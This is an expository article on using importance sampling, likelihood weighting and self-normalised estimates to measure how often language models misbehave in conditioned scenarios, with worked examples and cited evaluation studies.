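# Importance-weighted estimates of how AI models behave under conditioned prompts

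## What is being estimated, and how weights enter

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, trace it to 1950, when physicists wanted to estimate the probability that nuclear particles penetrate a shield. Very few particles do, so a faithful simulation wastes nearly all its runs. The remedy is to change the simulation so that more particles get through, then correct the count for that change.

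Evaluators of language models have a similar problem. They want to know how often a model does something undesirable, often in a particular scenario, such as one where the user is a nurse and the model has a tool that can order drugs. A *conditioned prompt* is a prompt, or a set of prompts, restricted to such a scenario. Each feature that the scenario fixes or shifts, such as the user's profession or the presence of the tool, is a *conditioning variable*. Ordinary logs contain few conversations that fit the scenario, and the behaviour may be rare even in those. So the evaluator samples from a distribution where the relevant cases are more common and weights each sample by how likely it was under the distribution of interest.

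### A probability for every response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has already written, and a sampler draws one. The probability of a whole response x to a prompt c is therefore a product, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write as

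p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute this number for a single response, but too many responses show a given behaviour to add it up over all of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of ten-token sequences at about 10⁴⁷ for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The sum therefore has to be estimated by sampling.

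A *judge*, usually another language model, labels each sampled response yes or no. The function h(x) is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and the rate of the behaviour is the average of h. In practice, the label comes from applying a threshold to a score, and a different threshold would define a different behaviour with a different rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted 0.75 and above as harmful. For sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, they required scores of at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

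### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The **rate for one fixed prompt** is the probability that a response sampled from the model shows the behavior of interest. It can be estimated by sending the prompt many times and counting how often the behavior appears. Angell and colleagues call this probability the query-risk; Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. Because the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from the sampler. Angell and colleagues found that the probability is very often small but not zero. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). When the model always picked the most likely token, its response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests yielded at least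 one harmful response.

**The rate over a distribution of prompts.** This rate is the average query-risk over incoming prompts, so the prompt varies as well as the output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version in which only the prompt varies. They drew random inputs and measured how often the model's top-ranked next token was a particular one, with no randomness in the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting and distinguishes it from fixed-prompt work on this basis. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used more realistic prompts, measuring rates over real conversations with an earlier model.

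Such a rate means nothing without a stated prompt distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by a fixed random recipe and treat the resulting probability as a property of the model and the recipe together. They warn against reading it as a forecast of what users will see.

These two rates can differ enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial intent. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated query-risk of about 1 in 8 million, while one rewording had an estimated query-risk of 0.28. That is the worst of 25 rewordings, so it overstates the typical spread, but it shows that a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk for the topic.

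**The rate given a scenario.** This is the average query-risk over only those prompts that meet the conditions:

P(behaviour | scenario) = P(behaviour and scenario) / P(scenario)

Suppose the nurse-with-ordering-tool scenario makes up 0.1% of traffic and the model misbehaves in 5% of those conversations. The scenario then adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall misbehavior rate, or 1 conversation in 20,000. An evaluator who looks only at the overall rate will see nothing alarming, even though a hospital that buys the product will see misbehavior in one conversation in twenty. Most of what follows concerns this third rate and a variant in which the conditions become more common but not universal.

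These rates differ from the chance that the behaviour happens at least once, which Jones and colleagues treat separately as the aggregate risk over n queries. The aggregate risk is one minus the product of (1 − query-risk) over all n queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the expected number of occurrences is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

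### Why plain sampling fails

If a behaviour has probability μ = 1 in 10,000, it appears on average once in 10,000 samples. In about 37% of such experiments it does not appear, so the estimate is zero. In another 26% it appears two or more times, so the estimate is at least double the true value.

With n independent samples, the variance of the observed share is μ(1 − μ)/n. Dividing the standard deviation by μ gives the relative error, which is close to 1/√(nμ) for small μ, as Garnier (2020) derives in *Rare event simulation*. Since nμ is the expected number of hits, one expected hit gives an error as large as μ itself. Reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred expected hits, or a million samples when μ is 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues suggest about a million samples for an event of probability 1 in 100,000, which would give about ten hits and an error of roughly 32%.

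At fixed n, the relative error grows without limit as μ shrinks. Tuffin, in *Rare event simulation*, adds that the usual confidence interval will mostly be (0, 0), which wrongly suggests certainty. *Uncertainty quantification and confidence intervals for naive rare event estimators* finds that the exact interval in that study is conservative but always achieves its stated coverage, whereas the normal approximation and the popular Wilson interval sometimes do not. For zero hits in 10,000 samples, the exact 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1 in 2,700. This interval is valid but too wide to help distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton make the same point with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, which a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish.

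Plain sampling works when the model takes little compute to run. For their reference values, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² samples, over four billion, through transformers of one to four layers. The lowest rate it can measure is much higher for a production model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its plain-sampling method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Adding a condition makes sampling harder because the probabilities multiply. If one conversation in 1,000 fits the scenario and one in 100 of those goes wrong, the combination turns up on average once in 100,000 draws.

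### The identity

Let p be the *target distribution*, the one the estimate is about, and q the *proposal distribution*, the one that supplies the samples. Multiply and divide by q:

μ = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = average of w(x) h(x) under q, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is the *importance weight*. The estimate of μ is the total weight of the hits among n samples drawn from q and labelled by the judge, divided by n. This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it averages out to μ. A common variant, the self-normalised estimate, divides by the sum of all the weights instead of by n. The identity holds whether x is a response to a fixed prompt (as in Angell and colleagues), the prompt itself (as in Wu and Hilton), or a whole conversation from a log.

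Suppose a model misbehaves with probability 0.0001 under the target distribution, and a tampered version of it misbehaves half the time. A bad response from the tampered version gets the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a good one gets 0.9999/0.5 = 1.9998. If we draw 100 responses from the tampered version and 50 are bad, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which is correct. With 60 bad responses the estimate is 0.00012, and with 40 it is 0.00008. The relative standard error is 10% with 100 samples, whereas plain sampling needs a million samples to reach the same error.

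### Coverage, variance and the ideal proposal

That example is too favorable because the model has only one way to misbehave. Suppose instead that there are two bad responses, A and B, each with probability 0.00005 under the target. The tampered model still misbehaves half the time, but it gives A probability 0.499 and B only 0.001. The weights are now about 0.0001 for A and 0.05 for B. In nine out of ten experiments with 100 samples, B never appears and the estimate is near 0.00005, half the true value, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. In most of the others, B appears once and the estimate jumps to about 0.00055, more than five times the true value. The estimator is unbiased, since the average over all experiments is still exactly 0.0001, but that doesn't make the estimate from a single experiment accurate.

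If the proposal had given B no probability, the estimate would have settled at half the truth no matter how many samples were drawn. The formal requirement is therefore that q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) h(x) > 0, so that the proposal can produce every response that contributes to the estimate. Angell and colleagues use a stronger condition, that q is positive wherever p is, whether or not the response is harmful. The weaker condition is enough for the estimate above because harmless responses contribute zero to the sum. *Coverage* in the practical sense is stricter than both conditions, because the proposal should give adequate probability, not just a nonzero amount, to every response that matters under the target.

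The variance formula puts a price on this. For n samples,

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · [ Σ p(x)² h(x) / q(x) − μ² ]

with the sum running over the responses that q can produce. The proposal stands in the denominator, so a bad response that is fairly likely under p and very unlikely under q can dominate the whole sum. In the example B accounts for nearly all of it, and the variance is about 250 times that of the version with a single bad outcome. It is still some 40 times smaller than the variance of plain sampling, which says something about how bad plain sampling is. The formula also explains why, as Elvira and Martino note, practitioners prefer a proposal that is spread too wide to one that is too narrow. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the range of outcomes: importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, and it can also produce infinite variance. With a finite vocabulary and a cap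 on response length the variance stays finite as long as the coverage condition holds, though it can be finite and hopeless.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts. The first shrinks as the proposal produces the behaviour more often. The second measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the different ways of producing it. In the A-and-B example, the first part is as small as in the more favourable case, so the extra variance comes entirely from the second. A proposal that produces the behaviour more often therefore doesn't necessarily give a lower-variance estimate.

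What would remove both parts? Only the target restricted to the behaviour:

q*(x) = p(x) h(x) / μ

This proposal produces only bad responses and makes each one more likely by the same factor, 1/μ, which is 10,000 in the example. Every sample then has weight exactly μ, so a single draw gives the answer with no error. But writing down q* requires already knowing μ, which is its denominator. It is still useful to aim for q*, and *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) points out that a proposal close enough to the optimum beats even perfect sampling from the target.

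### Two ways to measure the mismatch

Two standard measures of how far one distribution lies from another can both be read off the weights.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of p from q is the average of log w(x) when x comes from the target. The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of w(x) when x comes from the proposal. Since the weights average 1 under q, this variance equals the average of w² under q minus 1, which is also the average of w under p minus 1. Both divergences are zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, but large weights affect the chi-squared divergence much more. In the averages under the target, a weight of 10,000 enters the chi-squared divergence as 10,000 and the KL divergence as its natural logarithm, about 9.2.

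The chi-squared divergence is the one tied directly to variance. Dividing Var(μ̂) by μ² and setting n = 1 gives the chi-squared divergence of the ideal proposal q* from the proposal in use. For the behaviour with probability 1 in 10,000, it is 9,999 under plain sampling, 1 for the tampered model with one bad outcome, and about 250 for the one that neglects B. An evaluator who wants to measure many behaviours on the same samples cannot match q to a separate q* for each. The usual strategy then, according to Elvira and Martino, is to bring q close to the target p, which keeps the variance of the weights down whichever behaviour the judge scores.

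### A running example

Suppose we have a log of 100,000 conversations between users and a model. This size is realistic, since OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public chat dataset, in one of its tests. We describe each conversation by yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user mentions a profession or whether the model has a tool. *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026) similarly describes dialogues by attributes such as the user's main intent and politeness strategy, to compare a synthetic collection with a real one.

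In the log each attribute is present in 20% of conversations, independently of the others. The evaluator cares about a different population, perhaps the customers of a planned product, in which each attribute is present in 50%, again independently. The log is the proposal and the new population is the target. An attribute that is present multiplies a conversation's weight by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one that is absent multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A conversation with k of d attributes present has the weight

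w = 2.5ᵏ × 0.625ᵈ⁻ᵏ

With a single attribute this works well. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that have the attribute and in 0.1% of those that lack it. The log then contains 200 bad conversations among the 20,000 with the attribute and 80 among the other 80,000, a raw rate of 0.28%. Weighting gives (200 × 2.5 + 80 × 0.625) / 100,000 = 0.55%, the rate expected if half the conversations had the attribute. The KL divergence of the target from the log is 0.22 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.56, both small. If every target conversation had the attribute, the weights would be 5 and 0, which is equivalent to keeping the 20,000 matching conversations and discarding the rest.

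The example makes two assumptions that may not hold in real logs. First, because the weights depend only on the attributes, conversations with the same attributes must be alike, on average, in the log and in the target. Second, the attributes are independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The second assumption is plausible for at least some pairs. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) counts attributes in 600 training conversations and finds that several of the most common pairs occur together about as often as independence predicts, so they are common simply because each attribute is common by itself. Other attributes are surely correlated, and for those an evaluator would need the frequencies of the combinations.

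## Two ways to condition: in the prompt and by weighting

An evaluator can estimate how often a model misbehaves with nurses in two ways. One is to write the condition into the prompt by putting "I am a nurse" in front of a set of test questions, then run the model and count how often it misbehaves. The other is to leave the prompts as users wrote them and keep only those from nurses, or give those more weight. In the log of 100,000 conversations, for example, requiring an attribute gave weights of 5 and 0. The two methods measure different things, and their results can differ by a large factor, even though either could be reported as "misbehaviour rate, nurses".

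### What a written condition leaves out

Call the condition c and the rest of the prompt z, so that z covers the topic, the wording, the length and any earlier turns. Let r(c, z) be the model's misbehaviour rate on that prompt. Selecting from real traffic gives

Σ p(z | c) · r(c, z)

where p(z | c) describes what nurses in fact send. Writing the condition into test prompts gives

Σ t(z) · r(c, z)

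where t describes the evaluator's test set. The two agree if the test set looks like nurses' traffic, or if z makes no difference.

Suppose a model gets the dose wrong in 10% of questions about medication, whoever asks, and makes no such error elsewhere. If 40% of nurses' questions are about medication, the error rate among nurses is 4%. If only 2% of the test questions are about medication, pasting "I am a nurse" in front of all of them gives an error rate of 0.2%. The added sentence changes neither how the model answers nor what the questions are about, so the whole gap comes from nurses asking about medication more often.

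Another problem is that most nurses never mention their profession. A model may respond to the mention itself, in which case r(c, z) for a stated condition isn't the rate for people who fit the condition but don't state it. Several experiments from 2026 bear on this, all of them about demographic groups.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), while others only put the instruction into African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B refused 630 times (about 28%) when the prompt stated that the user was Black and 116 times (about 5%) when the prompt used the dialect. Nearly all of these were "soft" refusals, such as asking for the full prompt;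 only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright policy refusals. A plain instruction in standard English with no biography produced 95 soft refusals, close to the figure for the dialect. The stated biography therefore seems to have raised refusals, rather than the dialect lowering them, although Haq and Saldías call the effect a dialect jailbreak. The dialect was also a single scripted sentence, which differs from how people actually write.

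A much larger comparison, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), uses 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled the user's race with a label, a first name, a dialect or an earlier chatbot conversation held by a real person from that group. Three models were tested on each kind of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, at least two cues gave Black–White differences in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. In 32.4% of cases, an audit using only one cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues.

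Part of the reason is that the models rarely infer race from dialect or conversation history. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama-3.1-8B classified the user as Black for 99.4% of the prompts with a Black label, 14.5% of those in dialect, and under 2% of those with a conversation history. The rest is again due to z. Conversation histories raise the prompt's reading level and dialect lowers it, and reading level predicted the response in all nine combinations. OLMo2-7B shows this most clearly. It never classified a dialect user as Black, yet dialect produced larger disparities in it than in the other two models, so its answers changed because of the form of the language.

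Of these cues, real conversation histories are the closest to selecting from traffic, and Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared them directly with stated identities in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They ran seven models on questions ranging from medical advice to moral judgements, and looked for differences by age, gender and ethnicity in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Statements in the user's message gave significant differences in 20 of the 24, and human conversation histories in 9. On two of the tasks, the Black–White difference had opposite signs with histories and with statements. An evaluator who writes the condition into the prompt can therefore overstate an effect as well as miss it. The history result rests on only five conversations per group, with uncontrolled content, so some of the nine differences may come from those conversations rather than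 the groups. Across all tasks together, responses under different cues still correlated at 0.91 or more, so most of an answer depends on the question, but the cue can reverse the differences between groups, which are usually small.

The gap also appears in the models' internal activations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read an attribute from those activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on prompts with stated attributes scored 0.99 on more prompts of that kind and 0.43 on natural conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two other models showed almost the same pattern. The probes had to predict the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the drop isn't simply because users are hard to guess. Stated and inferred attributes seem to produce rather different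 activations.

Writing the condition into the prompt is still sometimes right. If a product inserts a line such as "the user is a nurse" from a stored profile, prompts with that line are the target distribution, and a log without it is a worse substitute. Adding the line while holding z fixed is also the right way to test whether the statement itself changes the model's behaviour, which a selected log can't show. But the rate a hospital would see among its nurses depends on p(z | c), so the evaluator has to select or weight prompts to estimate it.

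### Likelihood weighting in Bayesian networks

Selection is simple when a log records the condition and contains enough matches. Often it doesn't, so the evaluator has to simulate conversations and condition on something that happens partway through them. The standard method for this, *likelihood weighting*, comes from work on Bayesian networks in the late 1980s.

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Drawing a sample is easy because you can start with the variables that have no incoming arrows and work downwards. Conditioning is harder because the observed variables tend to be at the bottom.

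*Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks* (Fung and Chang, 2013), a 1989 workshop paper cited by the date of its online copy, gives an example with five variables. Metastatic cancer has a probability of 0.2. It raises the probability of a brain tumour from 0.05 to 0.2 and that of high blood calcium from 0.2 to 0.8. Either of those raises the probability of a coma from 0.05 to 0.8, and a tumour raises the probability of a severe headache from 0.6 to 0.8. The problem is to estimate the probability of a tumour in a patient who has a severe headache and is not in a coma.

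The older method, logic sampling, draws all five variables and throws the trial away unless it shows a headache and no coma. In this network it keeps 41% of trials. With more observations, or less likely ones, it keeps hardly any. Likelihood weighting works as follows:

1. Draw cancer from its table, then calcium and tumour from theirs, given the value drawn for cancer.
2. Do not draw coma or headache. Set them to what was observed.
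3. Look up the probability that the tables give to each observed value, given the values drawn, and multiply. This is the weight of the trial.
4. After many trials, divide the total weight of the trials with a tumour by the total weight of all trials.

A trial with a tumour gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. One with high calcium and no tumour gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and one with neither gets 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Over many trials, the weighted share with a tumour approaches 3.1%, down from 8% before the observations, because the absence of a coma lowers the probability of a tumour more than the headache raises it.

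Here the proposal is the network's prior distribution over the unobserved variables, and the target is their distribution given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the importance weight is the likelihood of the evidence divided by its overall probability. The overall probability is the same for every trial, so it cancels in step 4 and we don't need to know it.

Fung and Chang called the method evidence weighting. In their simulations, it was clearly more accurate than logic sampling for the same running time. *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks* (Shachter and Peot, 2013), from the same 1989 workshop, also studied the method, including in combination with a rival one.

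It was clear from the start that the method struggles with extreme likelihoods. If the tables give the observed values a probability of either 1 or 0, each weight is also 1 or 0, and the method reduces to logic sampling. Likelihoods close to 1 or 0 cause a milder version of this problem. Wexler and Geiger (2012) explain in *Importance Sampling via Variational Optimization* that the best proposal is the distribution of the unobserved variables given the evidence, and that the prior tends to be far from it when the evidence is unlikely. Fung and Chang's remedy was to reverse some arrows before sampling, so that the evidence comes earlier and the draws can take account of it. In a small network built to show the problem, reversing a single arrow made the estimate converge about 100 times faster. But reversing arrows requires recomputing the tables, which can become very large in a dense network.

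### Carrying it over to text

A language model is like a network in which every token has an arrow to all the tokens after it. The model samples from left to right, so how we condition on fixed text depends on where that text appears.

If all the fixed text comes first, no weighting is needed. The model computes the probability of each next token given the text so far, so prompting it with the fixed text and sampling the rest draws exactly from the model's own conditional distribution. The fixed text may still represent a population of users poorly.

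Now suppose the conversation has three parts: a user profile z, which the evaluator samples; a phrase e, which is fixed; and a reply y, which the model generates. The probability of the whole under the condition is

p(z, y | e) = p(z) · p(e | z) · p(y | z, e) / p(e)

The evaluator draws z from p(z), inserts e, and draws y from p(y | z, e). Dividing the target by this proposal leaves

w = p(e | z) / p(e)

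The reply needs no correction because the model samples it with the phrase already in context. Only the text before the phrase was sampled without conditioning on it. If there are several fixed passages, the weight is the product of their probabilities, each given everything before it. The probability of a passage is also a product of token probabilities, so the spread of the weights can grow quickly as the fixed text gets longer.

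Suppose 10% of a medical assistant's users are experts and 90% are novices. An expert uses the phrase "titrate to effect" with probability 0.3, and a novice with probability 0.01. After the phrase appears, the model misbehaves (say, by leaving out a safety warning) in 40% of conversations with experts and 5% of those with novices. How often does it misbehave across all users when the phrase appears?

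| User | Share of users | Probability of the phrase (weight) | Share × weight | Share given the phrase | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 77% | 40% |
| Novice | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 23% | 5% |

The phrase appears in 0.030 + 0.009 = 3.9% of conversations, and experts account for 77% of those. The misbehaviour rate is 0.77 × 40% + 0.23 × 5%, or about 32%.

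One shortcut is to sample users in their ordinary proportions, insert the phrase into every conversation and count how often the behavior occurs. This gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%, which is not a properly conditioned estimate. Every prompt contains the phrase, but nine in ten of the simulated users are still novices, most of whom would never have written it. Another shortcut is to fix the profile as "expert", which gives 40%, the rate for experts rather than for everyone who writes the phrase.

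With two kinds of user, the answer can be calculated from the table without sampling. Sampling becomes necessary when the profile is a page of free text with too many possible versions to list. The two-type case still shows how much weighting reduces precision. Each expert counts 30 times as much as each novice, so the result depends mostly on the tenth of the samples that are experts. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 17% of the samples. With 1,000 simulated conversations, the standard error of the 32% estimate is about 3.8 percentage points. If the evaluator instead let the users write freely and kept only the conversations containing the phrase, about 39 of the 1,000 would remain and the standard error would be about 7.5 points. Matching the precision of weighting this way would take roughly four times as many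 simulated conversations.

The least reliable parts of this estimate are the probabilities 0.3 and 0.01. In practice they would come from a language model that plays the user, so they would reflect that model's idea of how experts write. Experts don't always use more jargon than novices. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, found that novices' questions were longer, contained more jargon and came across as more expert, plausibly because novices borrowed their wording from the test questions. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, experts would make up 0.4% of the users who write the phrase, and the misbehaviour rate would be 5.1% instead of 32%. No diagnostic computed from the weights would reveal the mistake.

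### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The weight p(e | z) / p(e) contains p(e), the overall probability of the phrase, which is usually unknown. The *self-normalised estimate* gets round this:

μ̂ = Σ wᵢ h(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here h is again the judge's label. Any constant factor in the weights cancels between the numerator and denominator, so p(e | z) alone can serve as the weight. The estimate also stays between 0 and 1, which dividing by n doesn't guarantee. Step 4 of likelihood weighting uses this formula.

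The average of the unnormalised weights, Σ p(e | zᵢ) / n, is also an unbiased estimate of p(e). In the example it converges to 0.039, so the evaluator learns how common the scenario is from the same samples used to estimate how often the model misbehaves in it.

The estimate is biased. Its numerator and denominator, each divided by n, are unbiased, but the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. With 100 samples in the expert-and-novice example, the estimate averages about half a percentage point below the true 32%. This bias hardly matters next to a standard error of about 12 points, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. With only 10 samples, the estimate averages about 24%. In 35% of experiments that small, no expert is drawn, so all the weights are equal and the estimate reflects only the novices' behavior. In general, the bias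 is negligible when many samples share the weight, but it can be serious when the samples that should get most of the weight are likely to be missing.

Self-normalisation also requires the proposal to cover harmless responses as well as harmful ones, because the weights of harmless samples now enter the denominator. The appropriate coverage condition is therefore the stronger one that Angell and colleagues use. Likelihood weighting always meets this condition, since any profile that is possible given the phrase was already possible before conditioning on it.

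### Queries to sequence models

In 2022, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues brought these ideas to neural sequence models in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. They started from a text that the model continues, such as "Once upon a", and asked how likely a given word is to appear for the first time exactly K steps later, or before some other word. The opening needs no weights because the model just continues it, but the later event does because there are far too many continuations to add up.

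Their proposal distribution changes the model's own sampling only as much as the query requires. To find the probability that a word first appears at step 3, it removes the word from the vocabulary at steps 1 and 2, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and forces the word at step 3. The weight is the product, over the three steps, of the total probability that the allowed tokens had before rescaling. If the word had probability 0.02 at step 1, 0.05 at step 2 and 0.1 at step 3, the weight is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.093. Every sample satisfies the query, so none is thrown away, and the average weight is the estimate, with no need to self-normalise. Forcing the last word and weighting by its probability is likelihood weighting with a single observation at the end.

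The obvious alternative to importance sampling was beam search, which adds up the probabilities of likely continuations. Since it always leaves some out, it can only underestimate. In a test on 100 text openings, with four steps and a budget of about a thousand GPT-2 calls, the median relative error was 13% for importance sampling and 82% for beam search. GPT-2's vocabulary is too large for an exact sum, so the reference value came from a much longer run of the same importance sampler. That is fair for comparing the two methods at a small budget, but it could not detect anything that both runs of the sampler missed. On four datasets with smaller vocabularies, the best method was a hybrid that added up the likely continuations exactly and sampled the rest.

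The numbers come from GPT-2, a very old model, and cover only four tokens, so we can learn little from them about current use. The same construction applies to newer models and longer text, and so does a limitation that Boyd and colleagues point out. Their method estimates probabilities under the model, but it doesn't measure how well these match the process that produced the data.

An evaluator can answer a conditional question by dividing the result of one such query by the result of another. For example, the probability that a conversation contained a false claim, given that it ends with the user complaining, is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the complaint.

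### Hard conditions: inferring programs from examples

Likelihood weighting is hardest when the condition is either true or false, because every likelihood is then 1 or 0. Chan and Cotterell (2026) faced this case in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, where they tried to recover a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Their algorithm samples candidate programs from a language model, picks an input for which the candidates' outputs differ, requests the correct output, and repeats. Each answer is a true-or-false condition, so a program that gives any other output gets a weight of zero.

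Sampling programs from the model's initial distribution and discarding the failures would soon leave nothing. So when the weights become too uneven, the algorithm puts all the examples seen so far into the prompt and samples again. This is the counterpart of reversing the arrows in a Bayesian network: the evidence moves to the front, where the model can use it. But prompting with the new examples does not give the initial distribution restricted to programs that fit. It gives whatever the model writes when it sees those examples, so the algorithm needs a correction:

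w = (probability of the program under the initial prompt) × (1 if it fits all the examples, otherwise 0) / (probability of the program under the current prompt)

The prompt thus determines the proposal distribution, and the weights correct for the difference between it and the target distribution. The algorithm then computes the share of the total weight held by each group of programs that behave alike, which is a self-normalised estimate. It stops when one group holds more than half of the total weight.

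Exact weights are awkward to compute because the model reasons before it writes the program and may sample at a temperature other than 1, which changes the token probabilities. Chan and Cotterell ignored both and used only the probability of the final block of code under each prompt. They compared these approximate weights with exact weights, and with uniform weights that treat all fitting programs alike, on 100 problems and six models at temperature 1. Approximate and exact weights did about equally well. With Olmo3-7B, for instance, the algorithm needed 6.28 examples per problem with approximate weights, 6.27 with exact ones and 8.75 with uniform ones. Across the six models, it needed about 1 to 2.5 fewer examples with approximate weights than with uniform ones, with no significant difference in accuracy.

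This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who can't compute exact weights. The experiment measured how many examples the algorithm needed and whether it found the right program, but not the error of an estimated probability, which is what matters for a misbehaviour rate. A rough weight is often good enough to choose the next question but may still put a rate off by a factor of two. The probability ratio also affects the weights only after the algorithm has resampled, because in the first round the two prompts are identical and the weights are 1 or 0.

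In the main experiments, the algorithm started from a single example. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of runs ended with no sampled program that fitted the examples, so all the weights were zero and could not be normalised. In another 34% to 63% of runs, the algorithm settled on a wrong program. Chan and Cotterell trace much of this to the model's initial distribution, which gave its most probable program far more probability than the results justified. Weighting can't correct that, because the initial distribution is part of the target.

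Computing these weights also requires the probability of the same text under two different prompts, and likelihood weighting requires the probability of text that the model did not generate. Models with downloadable parameters provide both, but Chan and Cotterell note that closed interfaces may not. An evaluator who has only such an interface can write the condition into the prompt or select matching samples from a log, which may contain too few.

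## Why weights degenerate as conditions are added

A log that works well for one condition can be nearly useless for ten. In the running example, each attribute is present in 20% of the 100,000 logged conversations and in 50% of the target population. When one attribute shifts this way, the log is about as informative as 64,000 conversations sampled directly from the target, but when twenty do, that number falls to about 13. This is called *weight degeneracy*, where a few samples carry nearly all the weight and the rest hardly affect the estimate.

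### The multiplicative law

A conversation's weight is a product with one factor per attribute, 2.5 if the attribute is present and 0.625 if it is absent. When the attributes are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so the mean squared weight multiplies too. For one attribute it is

0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.5625

With many samples, the effective sample size (ESS) is close to the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight. Each added attribute therefore multiplies the ESS by about 1/1.5625 = 0.64, so with d attributes the ESS is about 0.64ᵈ times the number of samples. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) derives the same law for any target and proposal built from identical independent parts.

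The table compares this with the stricter case in which every target conversation must have all the attributes. Each attribute then keeps only 20% of the conversations.

| Attributes | ESS if each is shifted to 50% | Expected matches if all are required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 10,700 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,150 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 13 | about 1 in a billion |

With ten required attributes, the log would have to be about a hundred times larger before we could expect a single match.

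With ten shifted attributes, the log covers the target population unevenly, even though the ESS of 1,150 seems tolerable. The weights run from 0.009 for a conversation with none of the attributes to about 9,500 for one with all ten. Conversations with eight or more attributes make up 5.5% of the target population, but the log contains only roughly eight of them, each with a weight of about 600 or more. The most common kind of conversation in the log has two attributes and a weight of 0.15, so one conversation with eight attributes counts as much as 4,096 of those.

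Suppose the model misbehaves in 20% of conversations with eight or more attributes and never elsewhere. The true rate in the target is then 1.1%. A log contains 1.6 bad conversations on average, but about one log in five contains none and gives an estimate of zero. Each bad conversation in a log adds at least 0.6 percentage points to the estimate.

With twenty attributes, the log usually contains no conversation that has fourteen or more of them, although such conversations make up 5.8% of the target. The table's ESS of 13 is the theoretical value. The ESS computed from an actual log would usually be higher, because the log lacks the conversations with the largest weights.

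Small differences between proposals also compound. QuantEcon's *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process*, a lecture with worked code, applies the law to sequences of independent draws. One proposal has a mean squared weight of 1.234 per draw. To reach an ESS of 1,000, it needs 66,711 sequences of 20 draws, or about 36 million sequences of 50 draws. A better proposal, with a mean squared weight of 1.042 per draw, needs 2,262 sequences of 20 draws, or 7,699 of 50. Its mean squared weight per draw is only 16% smaller, but at 50 draws the other proposal needs nearly 5,000 times as many sequences.

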